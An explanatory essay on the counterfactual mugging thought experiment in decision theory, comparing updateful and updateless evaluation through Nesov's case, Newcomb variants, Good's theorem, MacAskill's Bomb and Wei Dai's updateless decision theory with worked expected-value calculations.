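# Prior or current knowledge: which evidence should an agent judge its policy from in counterfactual mugging?

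## The counterfactual mugging and its two answers

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory. A being that can predict people's choices tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the being asks a person for a small sum of money. If it lands heads, the being gives the person a far larger sum, provided it predicted that the person would pay on tails. The person learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails.

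Two ordinary ways of evaluating the choice give opposite answers. Both use the same sums of money and the same view of the predictor, and they differ only in the information set, meaning the evidence from which one evaluates an act or a plan. (In game theory, the term means a set of positions that a player cannot tell apart.) Paying is a pure loss given what the person knows after the toss, but being someone who pays is a very good bet given what a person would have known before it.

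### Nesov's case

Vladimir Nesov (2009) gave the problem its name and usual form in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Omega, the predictor, tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. Omega can predict what the agent would do if asked, even when the coin comes up heads and Omega never asks.

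Nesov added conditions that rule out easy reasons to refuse. Omega is completely honest and plays no tricks with words, so the agent cannot refuse by claiming that the toss or the prize was a fiction. The modest stakes make this honesty easier to accept. When commenters raised the demand from $100 to fifteen lives, someone replied that an agent should sooner conclude that it had gone insane than that Omega had really made such a demand.

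The deal is also unique, and the agent will never meet Omega again. One commenter's everyday version shows how much this matters. Two lottery tickets remain at $100 each, one of them worth $10,000, and a neighbour named Bob buys one for you while you are out. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Most people would pay him, but other commenters pointed out that Bob is a friend whose goodwill is worth having, and that he might do the same favour again. They also asked whether Bob would have withheld a winning ticket from someone who would not have repaid him for a losing one. Omega does withhold the prize from an agent who would not pay after losing, but paying Omega earns no goodwill or future favours.

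Nesov's agent could not commit itself to paying beforehand, because it learned of the game and the result at the same time. With advance notice, it could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refused Omega, and paying would then have been cheaper than refusing.

The last condition concerns whether the other outcome also happens somewhere. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every branch of a quantum event (each way it could turn out, with everything that follows) occurs in some world. Someone who accepts this might pay the $100 to enrich a counterpart in another world. Nesov therefore stipulates that the coin is deterministic, that it lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of worlds, and that the agent does not care about the rest, so nobody receives the $10,000 in any world that matters to the agent.

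A deterministic coin can still be fair in the sense the argument needs, because the even odds then describe what someone who doesn't know the result should believe. But a commenter in the discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging* noticed that Omega must also have decided to offer the bet without using advance knowledge of how the coin would land. If Omega offered such bets only when it foresaw tails, nobody who understood this would give heads an even chance.

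The idea is somewhat older than the name. The same thread includes a quotation from a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran about Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. In Korff's version, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. The god hands over a gold coin if and only if the traveller would have given a penny to a beggar in the god's place. Korff proposed that an agent plan all its future decisions to do best by its present expectations and then stick to the plan, which means giving the penny. Easwaran found this odd for a purely self-interested traveller. Korff replied that if people could get food in no other way, they would see the generous thriving, and generosity would spread. That reply depends on the daily meetings, whereas Nesov's version has only one encounter.

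### Probabilities and the two calculations

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it has, had or would have without a given piece of evidence. Updating replaces the probability of each claim with its probability conditional on what the agent has learned. For a claim A and evidence E the rule is

P(A given E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

E is Omega's request for $100. Before the toss, tails has probability 0.5, and Omega makes the request if and only if the coin lands tails. So P(tails and E) and P(E) are both 0.5, and updating on E raises the probability of tails to 1 and lowers the probability of heads to 0. The agent's current credences are its probabilities after updating on all the evidence it has.

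An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each weighted by the result's probability. Utility measures how much the agent wants a result. For simplicity, we can assume that it rises in proportion to money, so the sums can stay in dollars. The two calculations look like this.

| | From current credences (tails certain) | From the prior (heads and tails equally likely) |
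|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | -$100 | 0.5 × (-$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 |

Both columns come from one formula. If q is the probability of tails, paying when asked is worth

q × (-$100) + (1 - q) × $10,000,

and refusing is worth nothing whatever q may be. Setting q to 1 gives the left-hand column and setting it to 0.5 gives the right-hand one. The formula stays positive until q reaches about 0.99, so the argument for paying does not depend on the coin being exactly fair. It does not depend on a perfect predictor either. If Omega predicts correctly with probability R, whichever way the agent is disposed, the rule of paying does better from the prior whenever R exceeds 0.505.

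The remaining dispute is over why an agent that is certain of tails should give tails a probability other than 1 in the formula. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), a follow-up post on the same site, raises this problem by asking where the two figures of 0.5 come from. They were the right probabilities for someone who had not heard the result, but the agent has heard it.

The right-hand column also evaluates policies instead of acts. An act is done on one occasion, such as handing over this $100, while a policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. In the mugging, the agent might see Omega ask for money or report heads. Only the request calls for a decision, so the agent has two policies to compare, paying when asked and refusing when asked. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that choosing among policies better captures what "the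 best available action" means, but grants that choosing among acts often gives the same answer.

Evaluating policies instead of acts does not by itself give an agent a reason to pay, though. An agent that is sure of tails gives heads no weight, so if it compares policies by its current credences, it still finds paying $100 worse. The argument for paying needs a policy that covers both outcomes and probabilities that still give heads some weight. Wei Dai combined the two in updateless decision theory (UDT), set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and an agent that follows UDT pays. An agent is updateless if it follows the policy that is best according to a prior, even after evidence has ruled out some branches. It is updateful if it chooses by its current credences.

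### Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

Philosophers were arguing about another puzzle with a predictor long before Nesov's post. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, a person faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1 million or nothing. The person may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted that the person would take both. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the predictor Omega when he retold the puzzle in *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality*, and Nesov's post refers to that retelling and takes its Omega from it.

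Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news to learn one was going to perform. Suppose the predictor is right 90 percent of the time. Given that an agent will take only the opaque box, the probability that it contains the million is 90 percent, so the expected payoff is $900,000. Given that the agent will take both boxes, that probability is only 10 percent, and the expected payoff is $101,000. A follower of EDT therefore takes one box, and would do so for any accuracy above 50.05 percent.

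Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and nothing the person does now can change its contents. If p is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. A follower of CDT therefore takes both boxes.

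Neal (2026) observes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of debate about Newcomb's problem have produced no consensus. He argues for taking both boxes in versions of the problem that people could actually stage. He too treats utility as proportional to money, but notes that this is only for convenience, since one could adjust the amounts for an agent who valued money differently.

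On the usual reading, followers of CDT and EDT both refuse to pay in the mugging, even though they disagree about Newcomb's problem. A follower of CDT refuses because paying causes only the loss of $100. A follower of EDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the contents of the opaque box are still unknown, so the choice can be good news about them. Neal makes this ignorance part of the problem by allowing participants to know everything about the setup except the prediction. In the mugging, the agent already knows that the coin landed tails and the $10,000 is not coming, so learning that it will pay tells it only that it will be $100 poorer. This holds as long as the agent is certain that it is the real person and not a simulation Omega is running to make its prediction.

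Someone can therefore accept either answer to Newcomb's problem and still not know whether an agent should keep giving weight to an outcome it knows did not occur.

### Three candidates for the information set

The most obvious evidence to use is what the agent knows now. It knows the result of the toss, that Omega is honest, the terms of the deal and that the deal will not be repeated. Given this evidence, q is 1 and paying is worth -$100.

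Another candidate is what the agent knew or would have believed earlier. The phrase "before the toss" is too loose a description of this, because Nesov's agent never had the knowledge on which paying is worth $4,950. Before the toss it had not heard of Omega's game, and by the time it heard of the game it also knew the result. The $4,950 is calculated from a hypothetical state of knowledge, which is the agent's present evidence without the outcome of the coin toss.

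The agent must choose how much evidence to set aside, and that choice can change the answer. A commenter under Nesov's post imagined a second honest predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If p is now the probability of meeting No-mega and not Omega, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 - p) × $4,950, and refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about one third. An agent that judges its policy from what it knew before either predictor appeared has to estimate p, while one that sets aside only the result of the toss already knows that it has met Omega and can ignore No-mega.

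Removing too little knowledge also causes trouble. In the discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging*, a supporter of paying first proposed that an agent do whatever its past self would have committed to, given perfect knowledge. He then saw that a past self with perfect knowledge would have known the coin would land tails, and so would not have committed to paying. He remained sure that paying was right, but admitted that he could not say which possible worlds the agent should add up, or by what rule. It is at least clear what knowledge to leave out when the puzzle uses a coin, but if it uses a digit of pi instead, it is much less clear what it would mean not to know the result.

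The remaining candidate is what the agent would have known if the coin had landed the other way. On heads, it would have known that the coin landed heads, q would be 0, and a policy of paying on tails would be worth the full $10,000. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term "observation counterfactual" for imagining the world as it would be if one had observed different facts, and illustrates it with a card game that involves no announcement from a predictor. Alice draws a card that is either high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who can predict her habits very well, then states how probable he thinks it is that her card is high, and the higher his figure, the more she loses. Once Alice holds a low card, she does best by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses heavily whenever she draws a high one. To see this problem while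 holding a low card, she has to consider what would happen if she held a high one.

Few people would judge a choice wholly from a branch that did not happen, and Alice should not forget that her card is low. She has to decide how much weight to give the other hand. In the mugging, weighting the tails standpoint (-$100) and the heads standpoint ($10,000) equally gives $4,950 again, and those equal weights are the prior probabilities of the toss.

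## Choosing by the evidence the agent holds

An updateful agent updates its probabilities on everything it has learned, then picks the act with the highest expected utility under those probabilities. In the mugging, Omega's request makes the agent certain that the coin landed tails, so it compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses. The size of the prize for heads makes no difference, even at $10 million, because the agent multiplies it by a probability of zero.

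CDT and EDT disagree about Newcomb's problem because they use different probabilities in the second step. A follower of EDT treats its act as evidence about what is in the opaque box, while a follower of CDT gives the box the same chance of being full whichever act it considers.

The mugging leaves no room for this disagreement. Once a claim has probability 1, further evidence cannot lower it:

P(tails given pay) = P(tails and pay) / P(pay) = P(pay) / P(pay) = 1.

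So a follower of EDT remains certain of tails when it considers paying. A follower of CDT does too, because paying cannot cause the coin to have landed heads, so both refuse.

This result does not require complete certainty. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.5 percent chance that it has misheard, that the coin landed heads, and that the prize is still to come. For an agent that follows EDT, paying is worth 0.005 × $10,000 - 0.995 × $100 = -$49.50, so it still refuses. It would pay only if that chance exceeded about 1 percent. An agent that follows CDT refuses however large the chance is, because Omega has already made its prediction and paying now would not cause Omega to hand over the prize.

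### The case for refusing

Nesov grants in *Counterfactual Mugging* that handing over the money seems absurd once the coin has landed, because nothing good comes of it. An agent that refuses can agree that its disposition to refuse would have cost it $10,000 had the coin landed heads. It denies that this is a reason to pay, since the coin landed tails and no one lost $10,000.

A refuser can also use Yudkowsky's argument, from his retelling of Newcomb's problem, that rational agents should win and should drop any way of reasoning that makes them lose, even though he meant it as a reason to take one box. An agent facing Omega can keep its $100 just by declining, and Nesov remarks that the only thing keeping Omega from the money is the agent's own "ritual of cognition". Nesov leaves open whether paying for a purely counterfactual benefit counts as winning.

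In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) turned the intuition into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. When an agent has no uncertainty about the state of the world or the utility of each action, "the decision-maker should choose the action that maximises utility". The agent doesn't need expected utility theory, or a view on CDT and EDT, because it has no uncertainty to average over. In the mugging, the agent knows that refusing leaves it with $100 more than paying, so under the principle it should refuse.

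Someone might object that no careful reasoner is ever completely certain of a fact about the world. MacAskill replies that anything in an agent's evidence has probability 1 for that agent, and that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

The principle is less useful against someone who already thinks the agent should pay. Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind and commented on MacAskill's draft, replied that he would accept a version of it only for outcomes that were certain from the prior. In the mugging, heads and tails were equally likely from the prior, so his version does not apply. The two sides disagree about whether certainty acquired later should count in the same way, and a refuser needs some further reason to think it should.

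### Total evidence and Good's theorem

One possible reason comes from Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, which requires a person to take account of all the evidence currently available when working out probabilities. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts a challenge that A. J. Ayer raised in 1957. Suppose you are considering a bet on a horse named Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride, and another given that fact and many others. If a probability is a logical relation between a claim and some evidence, both figures are correct. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to base the bet on the second.

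The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a short proof that free information never lowers expected utility. Let H stand for the possible states of the world, E for the possible results of an observation, and u(a, H) for the utility of act a in state H. An agent that chooses without looking can expect

max over a of [ sum over H of P(H) × u(a, H) ].

An agent that looks first can expect

sum over E of P(E) × max over a of [ sum over H of P(H given E) × u(a, H) ].

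The second figure is never smaller than the first, because an agent that looks can still do whatever it would have done without looking. It gains if some results make another act better.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate this with an even-money $1 bet on a racehorse. Suppose the horse has a 50 percent chance of winning, so the bet is worth nothing on average. A free tip is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and each forecast is right 80 percent of the time. Someone who hears the tip bets only if it forecasts a win, and so gains an average of 0.5 × (0.8 × $1 - 0.2 × $1) = $0.30.

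Others found the result before Good. Torsell traces it to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a proof by Leonard Savage, and shows that Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931. But Good also applied the result to evidence a person already has. He treated that evidence as a record, and consulting the record as one more free observation, so the theorem gives a practical reason to use everything one knows.

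That reasoning doesn't hold in the mugging. The theorem requires, as Ahmed and Salow put it, that making the observation not affect any event on which the success of an available act depends, and Omega's prize depends on what the agent would do after hearing "tails". If the reasoning did hold, it would be a strong argument for refusing, because an agent that pays would be ignoring a free and perfectly reliable record of how the coin landed.

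### Paying not to know

A small change to the mugging shows how much this matters. In this version, Omega explains the deal before the agent knows how the coin landed, and lets it choose whether to hear the result first. If the agent chooses not to hear it, Omega asks whether it will accept losing $100 on tails in return for $10,000 on heads. Omega asks this whichever way the coin landed, and acts on the answer. If the agent chooses to hear the result, the original rules apply.

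An agent that doesn't know how the coin landed agrees to pay on tails, because the deal is worth $4,950 on average. An agent that knows the coin landed tails refuses, and Omega, foreseeing this refusal, pays nothing on heads.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay uninformed and say yes | $10,000 | -$100 | $4,950 |
| Hear the result, then choose | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Value of hearing it according to Good's formula | $10,000 | $0 | $5,000 |

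The last row shows where the proof fails. Good's formula uses the best act for each result separately, so it combines the $10,000 on heads with a refusal on tails. No agent can have both when Omega predicts perfectly. The agent should therefore be willing to pay up to $4,950 to avoid hearing how the coin landed.

The figure depends on several assumptions. The agent must learn the terms before the result, which Nesov's agent did not do. It must also expect to refuse once it hears "tails", and have no way to bind itself to pay. Omega's question must not reveal the result. A follower of CDT will say yes only if its answer causes Omega to pay on heads. If Omega relied on an earlier prediction instead, a follower of CDT would treat the prize as already settled and say no even without knowing the result.

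The price also falls if Omega makes mistakes. If it is right 90 percent of the time about what an informed agent would do, it will wrongly reward a refuser one time in ten when the coin lands heads. Hearing the result is then worth 0.5 × 0.1 × $10,000 = $500, and the most the agent should give up is $4,450. The calculation also assumes that utility is proportional to money. An agent that paid the full $4,950 would have an even chance of ending up $5,050 richer or $5,050 poorer, and a cautious agent would offer less.

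Wheeler defends Good's principle by arguing that its supposed exceptions all involve a hidden cost of learning. This fits counterfactual mugging, since an agent that hears the result loses its chance of the prize. The case is then no exception to the principle, which covers only free information, but the agent still expects to do better if it doesn't hear the result.

Ahmed and Salow suggest a safer principle, which they developed for other exceptions, such as a clock that one can read only roughly. They say that a rational agent will make its act depend on the answer to a question whenever it can freely do so, and they count acting the same way whatever the answer as a form of dependence. In the modified mugging, an agent that settles its response in advance can therefore choose "yes either way" and keep the $4,950. An updateful agent that waits for the result loses this option because it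 will refuse on tails.

The example removes Good's reason for thinking that an agent always does best to act on everything it has learned. It doesn't show that an agent should pay once it has heard "tails". Not knowing the result was worth $4,950 before the coin was flipped, but the agent can't recover that value by paying now. The example also doesn't count against the principle of total evidence as a rule about belief, since an updateless agent is just as certain of tails as an updateful one.

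### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem, at least for followers of EDT. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a version in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has taken this into account. A follower of EDT who looks will take both boxes whatever it sees, so the predictor will probably have left the opaque box empty. A follower of EDT therefore declines to look. If it is confident that it won't look and will take one box, Good's formula gives looking a value of close to $1,001,000, the payoff from a full box plus the extra $1,000, even though an agent that looks will almost never get that much.

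In the transparent version of the problem, the agent cannot avoid seeing what is in both boxes. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the million, would leave the $1,000. An agent that sees a full box can take $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, and one that sees an empty box can take $1,000 or nothing. Agents that follow CDT or EDT take both boxes in either case, as Guaranteed Payoffs requires.

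Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. An agent that always takes both boxes can expect

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

An agent that leaves the $1,000 when it sees the million, and takes it otherwise, can expect

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

A follower of CDT takes both boxes and can expect $11,000 whether the lid is transparent or opaque. A follower of EDT takes one box if the lid is opaque and can expect $990,000, but takes both if it is transparent and can expect only $11,000. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 to keep the lid opaque.

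An updateful agent can reply that someone looking at an empty box cannot get $1 million by any choice, so taking the $1,000 is the best remaining option. It can add that the predictor gives better options to people who will leave money behind, but this doesn't show that leaving money behind is wise. MacAskill proposes judging acts and characters separately, so that it can be right to become the sort of person who leaves the $1,000 and still wrong to leave it when the time comes. This is consistent, but an agent that always does what this view calls the right act will usually find the box empty.

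Guaranteed Payoffs also causes trouble for people who take one box in the ordinary problem but refuse to pay Omega, because the usual argument for taking both boxes already relies on it. They may say the cases differ because they know how the coin landed but not what is in the opaque box. But a friend who could see into the opaque box and wanted the agent to end up as rich as possible would advise taking both boxes, since that yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. The agent can work out this advice without hearing it, and a one-boxer goes against it.

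One-boxers can reply that the principle covers only what the agent knows. But then they must accept that they would change their choice as soon as they saw inside the box, whatever it held, and that they should pay to avoid seeing. Someone who takes both boxes in both versions does not have this problem.

### MacAskill's Bomb

The examples so far have shown what an agent loses by acting on what it sees, but MacAskill designed a case to show what it could lose by not doing so. He was criticizing functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed. An agent that follows FDT chooses as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including in a predictor's simulation of the agent.

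In MacAskill's case, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent, and her rule was to put a bomb in Left if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and to put nothing there if she predicted Left. Her failure rate is 1 in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right and so had put the bomb in Left. The agent is the only person left in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another predictor's choice.

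MacAskill says that a follower of FDT takes Left. If its procedure outputs Left, it did so in the simulation too, so the predictor would have put no bomb there and the agent would save $100. An agent disposed to take Left burns only if the predictor errs, which has a probability of 1 in 10^24, while an agent disposed to take Right always loses $100. Judged from before the prediction, Left is therefore the better policy unless the agent considers burning to death worse than losing $10^26. But the agent can see the bomb, and under Guaranteed Payoffs it should pay the $100 and live, as followers of CDT and EDT do.

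This is harder to accept than paying Omega, because the agent gives up its life instead of $100. Demski still accepts the verdict. He compares an agent that burns to a gambler who lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, which was still a good bet to take. In his view, a description of a decision problem should include how agents come to face it, and in Bomb almost no agent disposed to take Left ever sees a bomb.

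MacAskill also objected to judging choices from the prior in general. Suppose you used to expect that you would prefer avocado sandwiches, but have now tasted both kinds and prefer hummus. He argues that if you judged from the prior, you would choose avocado. Demski answers that the agent uses the prior to rank policies, and that the best policy is to choose whichever sandwich you turn out to like. An agent that judges from the prior can therefore still respond to what it learns. Judging from the prior and judging from current knowledge lead to different choices only in special cases, such as when a predictor reacts to what the agent would do in circumstances that may not arise.

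Even in Bomb, the best policy depends on what the predictor simulated. Wei Dai pointed out in the discussion of MacAskill's essay that the simulated agent may have seen an empty Left box. In that case, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb, so even an updateless agent takes Right when it sees a bomb. The objection works only if the predictor considered what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

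*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a post from August 2025, disputes MacAskill's claim that the agent takes Left knowing that it will burn. The predictor simulated the agent, and the simulation saw the same things as the real agent, so an agent looking at the bomb cannot tell which one it is. If it is the simulation, taking Left harms nobody and leads the predictor to leave the real box empty. The post compares this to waking up in one of two identical rooms after a coin toss, with no memory of which room goes with heads. A box in front of you contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. The post argues that you should take the box, and that it makes no sense to ask what you should do given tails, because you can't tell that the coin landed tails.

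This is a good reply to the case as MacAskill wrote it, provided that the simulated agent also saw a bomb. An agent that would take Left will almost never find a real bomb there, so if it sees one, it is almost certainly the simulation. It then isn't certain of its payoffs, so Guaranteed Payoffs does not apply. The reply assumes that the simulated agent cares what happens to the real one. Wei Dai notes that an agent that cared only about itself would take Right, since a simulation that is about to end has nothing to gain from either box.

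But the reply works by changing what the agent knows. It does not show that an agent should ever set aside something it knows, and an updateful agent could accept all of it. A commenter under the post showed the difficulty by replacing the simulation with a predictor who carefully analyses the agent's brain. The agent then has little reason to think it might be a simulation, yet a follower of FDT would apparently still take Left.

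Other commenters answered that the note changes the problem because an agent can respond to it, for instance by always doing the opposite of the prediction in it. A predictor who always left such an agent a truthful note would always be wrong, so it could not have a failure rate of 1 in a trillion trillion. One commenter argued that, once policies can depend on whether there is a note and on its contents, a follower of FDT would take Right under most ways of filling in the details.

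That objection shows that MacAskill's description is incomplete, but it can be completed. Suppose the predictor studies the agent's brain only to find out whether the agent would take Left or Right if it saw a bomb in Left and a note like this one. She puts a bomb in Left if the answer is Right, and leaves Left empty if the answer is Left. She gets the answer wrong in one case in a trillion trillion. If an agent disposed to take Left sees the bomb, the agent then knows that it is not a simulation and that the predictor has made her one mistake. The August 2025 reply does not help here, so a defender of Left has to rely on Demski's comparison with the gambler.

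People still disagree about whether that is enough. *Functional Decision Theory*, a June 2026 post, calls the theory's supposed recommendations "extremely implausible on their face". *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, published the following month, keeps the recommendations but presents them as cooperation with one's past self. Its author expects people who find them absurd to accept them more easily in that form.

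## Choosing the policy that a prior ranks best

An agent that pays Omega, or takes Left in Bomb, may know exactly what its choice will cost. It pays because it ranks its policies by a prior and follows the best one, even after learning something that makes that policy look bad. It starts by listing its policies and working out what each is worth:

EU(policy) = sum over o of P(o) × E[U given o and policy].

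Here o is an observation the agent might make, and P(o) is its prior probability. The last factor is the agent's expected utility if it observes o and has that policy. The agent picks the policy with the highest total. It uses its actual observation only after that, to look up the action the policy assigns to it.

In the mugging, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 under the prior, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. An agent that hears the request does what the better policy prescribes for that case, which is to pay.

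This procedure is more useful as a standard for judging choices than as a method for making them, because few agents could carry it out in full. Two actions and ten possible observations already give 2^10 = 1,024 policies. The list of observations must also cover everything the agent might ever see, but *Embedded Agency* points out that a realistic agent sometimes thinks of possibilities that its earlier self could not have planned for.

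### When updating makes no difference

In most decisions, this procedure and ordinary updating give the same answer. Suppose that the utility after each observation depends only on what the agent does there, and that its policy has no bearing on which observations it makes. Write a(o) for the action a policy assigns to o, and u(o, a) for the expected utility of doing a after observing o. Then

EU(policy) = sum over o of P(o) × u(o, a(o)).

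Each action appears in only one term, so the agent can maximise the sum one term at a time. Within a term, P(o) is the same positive factor for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. For each o, the agent chooses the action with the highest u(o, a), which is also the action an updateful agent chooses after updating on o.

Wei Dai gave an example of this in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, an agent states a probability that the next ball will be red and is scored on accuracy. The policy with the best average score is to state 5/10 at first, 4/9 if the first ball was red, and 3/8 if the second was red too. An updateful agent would state the same figures, but the updateless agent reaches them without changing the probabilities it uses to rank policies, because each score depends only on one prediction and one ball.

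The mugging is different because the same action affects both terms:

- tails: 0.5 × (-$100) if the policy is to pay on request, and nothing otherwise
- heads: 0.5 × $10,000 if the policy is to pay on request, and nothing otherwise.

An agent that updates on the request drops the heads term from its calculation, even though its response to the request determines the size of that term. If Omega instead gave every agent $10,000 on heads, regardless of what the agent would have done on tails, the heads term would be $5,000 under either policy. Paying would then score $4,950 and refusing $5,000, so an updateless agent would refuse too.

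The sum also fails to separate when a policy affects what the agent is likely to observe, because P(o) becomes P(o given policy). LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives the example of a woman who has threatened to hunt down a man and beat him up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen, carrying out the threat only costs her more. But suppose a theft costs her $100, retaliating costs another $300, and he would steal with probability 0.5 if her policy were to let it go but 0.05 if it were to retaliate. Letting it go has an expected cost of 0.5 × $100 = $50, and retaliating has an expected cost of 0.05 × $400 = $20. Judged from the prior, retaliating is the better policy because she will rarely have to do it.

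*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* argues that agents that choose policies this way outperform agents that condition on what they observe. One of the available policies is to respond to each observation as an updateful agent would, so the best policy can't be worse than that one if both are scored by the prior. But an updateful agent that has heard "tails" scores policies by its current credences, and by those the policy that the prior ranks best is $100 worse than refusing. The argument won't persuade this agent unless it already has some reason to care about the earlier ranking.

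### Dai's theory and its correction

Dai published his proposal on 13 August 2009, five months after Nesov's post, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. He had not yet named it updateless decision theory. He imagined the agent as a computer program, S, that takes all its memories and sense data as input X and returns its choice as output Y. The agent also has a description of the world, either as a single program or as a list of programs that the world might be. These world programs run S at certain points.

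The agent asks what would follow if S returned Y when given X. Every part of the world that runs S on X would receive Y. There would also be consequences wherever something else computes the same answer, such as a predictor working out what S would do. Dai calls these logical consequences, and they don't require S to cause anything in the predictor.

Dai wrote the mugging as a short program, described here with heads and tails swapped. On tails, the program runs S, the agent's decision program, on the input "tails" and takes $100 from the agent if the output is "give $100". On heads, it runs Omega's prediction of S's output on "tails" and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". The agent weights the two runs equally and sees that the output "give $100" raises the total. It can ignore any program that neither gives it the input it received nor depends on its output in some other way.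 The heads run does depend on its output, so the agent keeps that run in the calculation and never sets its probability to zero.

To do this, the agent has to judge how the world programs would run if it gave one output or another. Dai assigned this job to a "mathematical intuition" and left its workings as an open problem. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out the rest formally. On receiving X, the agent gives each possible output Y the score

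EU(Y on input X) = sum over E of M(X, Y, E) × U(E).

E is a complete history of all the world programs, and U(E) is its utility. M(X, Y, E) is the mathematical intuition's probability that E would occur if the agent returned Y on X.

This version chooses an output only for the input that has arrived, and Dai later noticed that such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. LessWrong's page illustrates the problem with a coin toss. Someone shows the agent the result and offers it a choice of $10 or $20, but also simulates what it would have chosen had the coin landed the other way. If the two choices differ, the agent gets nothing. Choosing $20 in both cases is best. But suppose the agent sees heads, thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it would have chosen $10 on tails, and doesn't think its present choice affects that. It then values the $10 at 0.8 × $10 = $8 and the $20 at 0.2 ×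 $20 = $4. It takes the $10, and would have taken it on tails for the same reason.

The agent needs to do more than recognise that its two choices will match, as Dai's own example shows. Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and gives each $10 only if one picks option A and the other picks option B. Both options look worthless if each copy assumes that the other will choose as it does. If each instead assumes that the other will choose differently, the options look equally good, and both copies may choose A.

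Dai's corrected version, UDT 1.1, scores whole mappings from inputs to outputs. In McAllister's notation, a mapping f is worth

EU(f) = sum over E of M(f, E) × U(E).

The agent finds the best mapping without using its input, then returns the output that mapping assigns to its actual input. The coin example has four mappings. Choosing $20 both times is worth $20, choosing $10 both times is worth $10, and the two mixed mappings are worth nothing. In the example with copies, the agent can pick "A if numbered 1, B if numbered 2", and each copy will carry out its part. In the mugging, only one observation requires a decision, so the correction makes no difference and both versions pay.

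### Policies and priors are separate choices

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* uses "updateless" for theories that select policies, because their agents pick a policy before updating on what they observe. This description combines two choices that an agent can make separately: whether to compare single actions or whole policies, and whether to score them by the prior or by current credences. Each combination of these choices gives an answer in counterfactual mugging.

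| What the agent compares | Scored by current credences | Scored by the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in response to the request | Refuses (CDT and EDT) | Pays (Dai's first version) |
| Whole policies | Refuses | Pays (UDT 1.1) |

An agent that ranks whole policies by its current credences still refuses to pay, because it multiplies the prize for heads by a credence of zero. Its answer in the mugging changes only if it uses its prior instead, whether it ranks actions or policies. Comparing policies matters in cases like the choice between $10 and $20, where the agent has to coordinate its responses to different observations.

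An agent that scores a single action by the prior has to define "paying" carefully. The agent hands over $100 only on tails, so conditioning the prior on that event makes tails certain, and paying looks like a pure loss again. Dai avoids this by considering what S outputs when given the request. S has some output for that input even if the coin lands heads and Omega never asks. So even Dai's first version treats the action as part of a policy, although it chooses the policy's outputs one input at a time.

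### How likely heads must be, and how accurate Omega

Dai wrote that paying is best if it makes Omega more likely to predict payment "by a sufficiently large margin". It is easy to work out how large. Let h be the prior probability of heads. Let d be the probability that Omega rewards a payer on heads, minus the probability that it rewards a refuser on heads. Paying is the better policy when

h × d × $10,000 > (1 - h) × $100.

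With a perfect predictor, d is 1, and paying is the better policy if h is greater than 1/101. With a fair coin, paying is better if d is greater than 0.01. If Omega is right with probability R about payers and refusers alike, d is 2R - 1, so with a fair coin R must be greater than the familiar threshold of 50.5 percent for paying to be better.

Without the assumption of equal accuracy, Omega's overall success rate may not reveal how differently it treats payers and refusers, which an agent needs to know when deciding whether to pay. If Omega predicts that everyone will pay, it is right about every payer but also rewards every refuser, so d is 0 and paying does $50 worse on average than refusing. If it recognises every payer but mistakes 99.5 percent of refusers for payers, d is only 0.005 and refusing is still the better policy.

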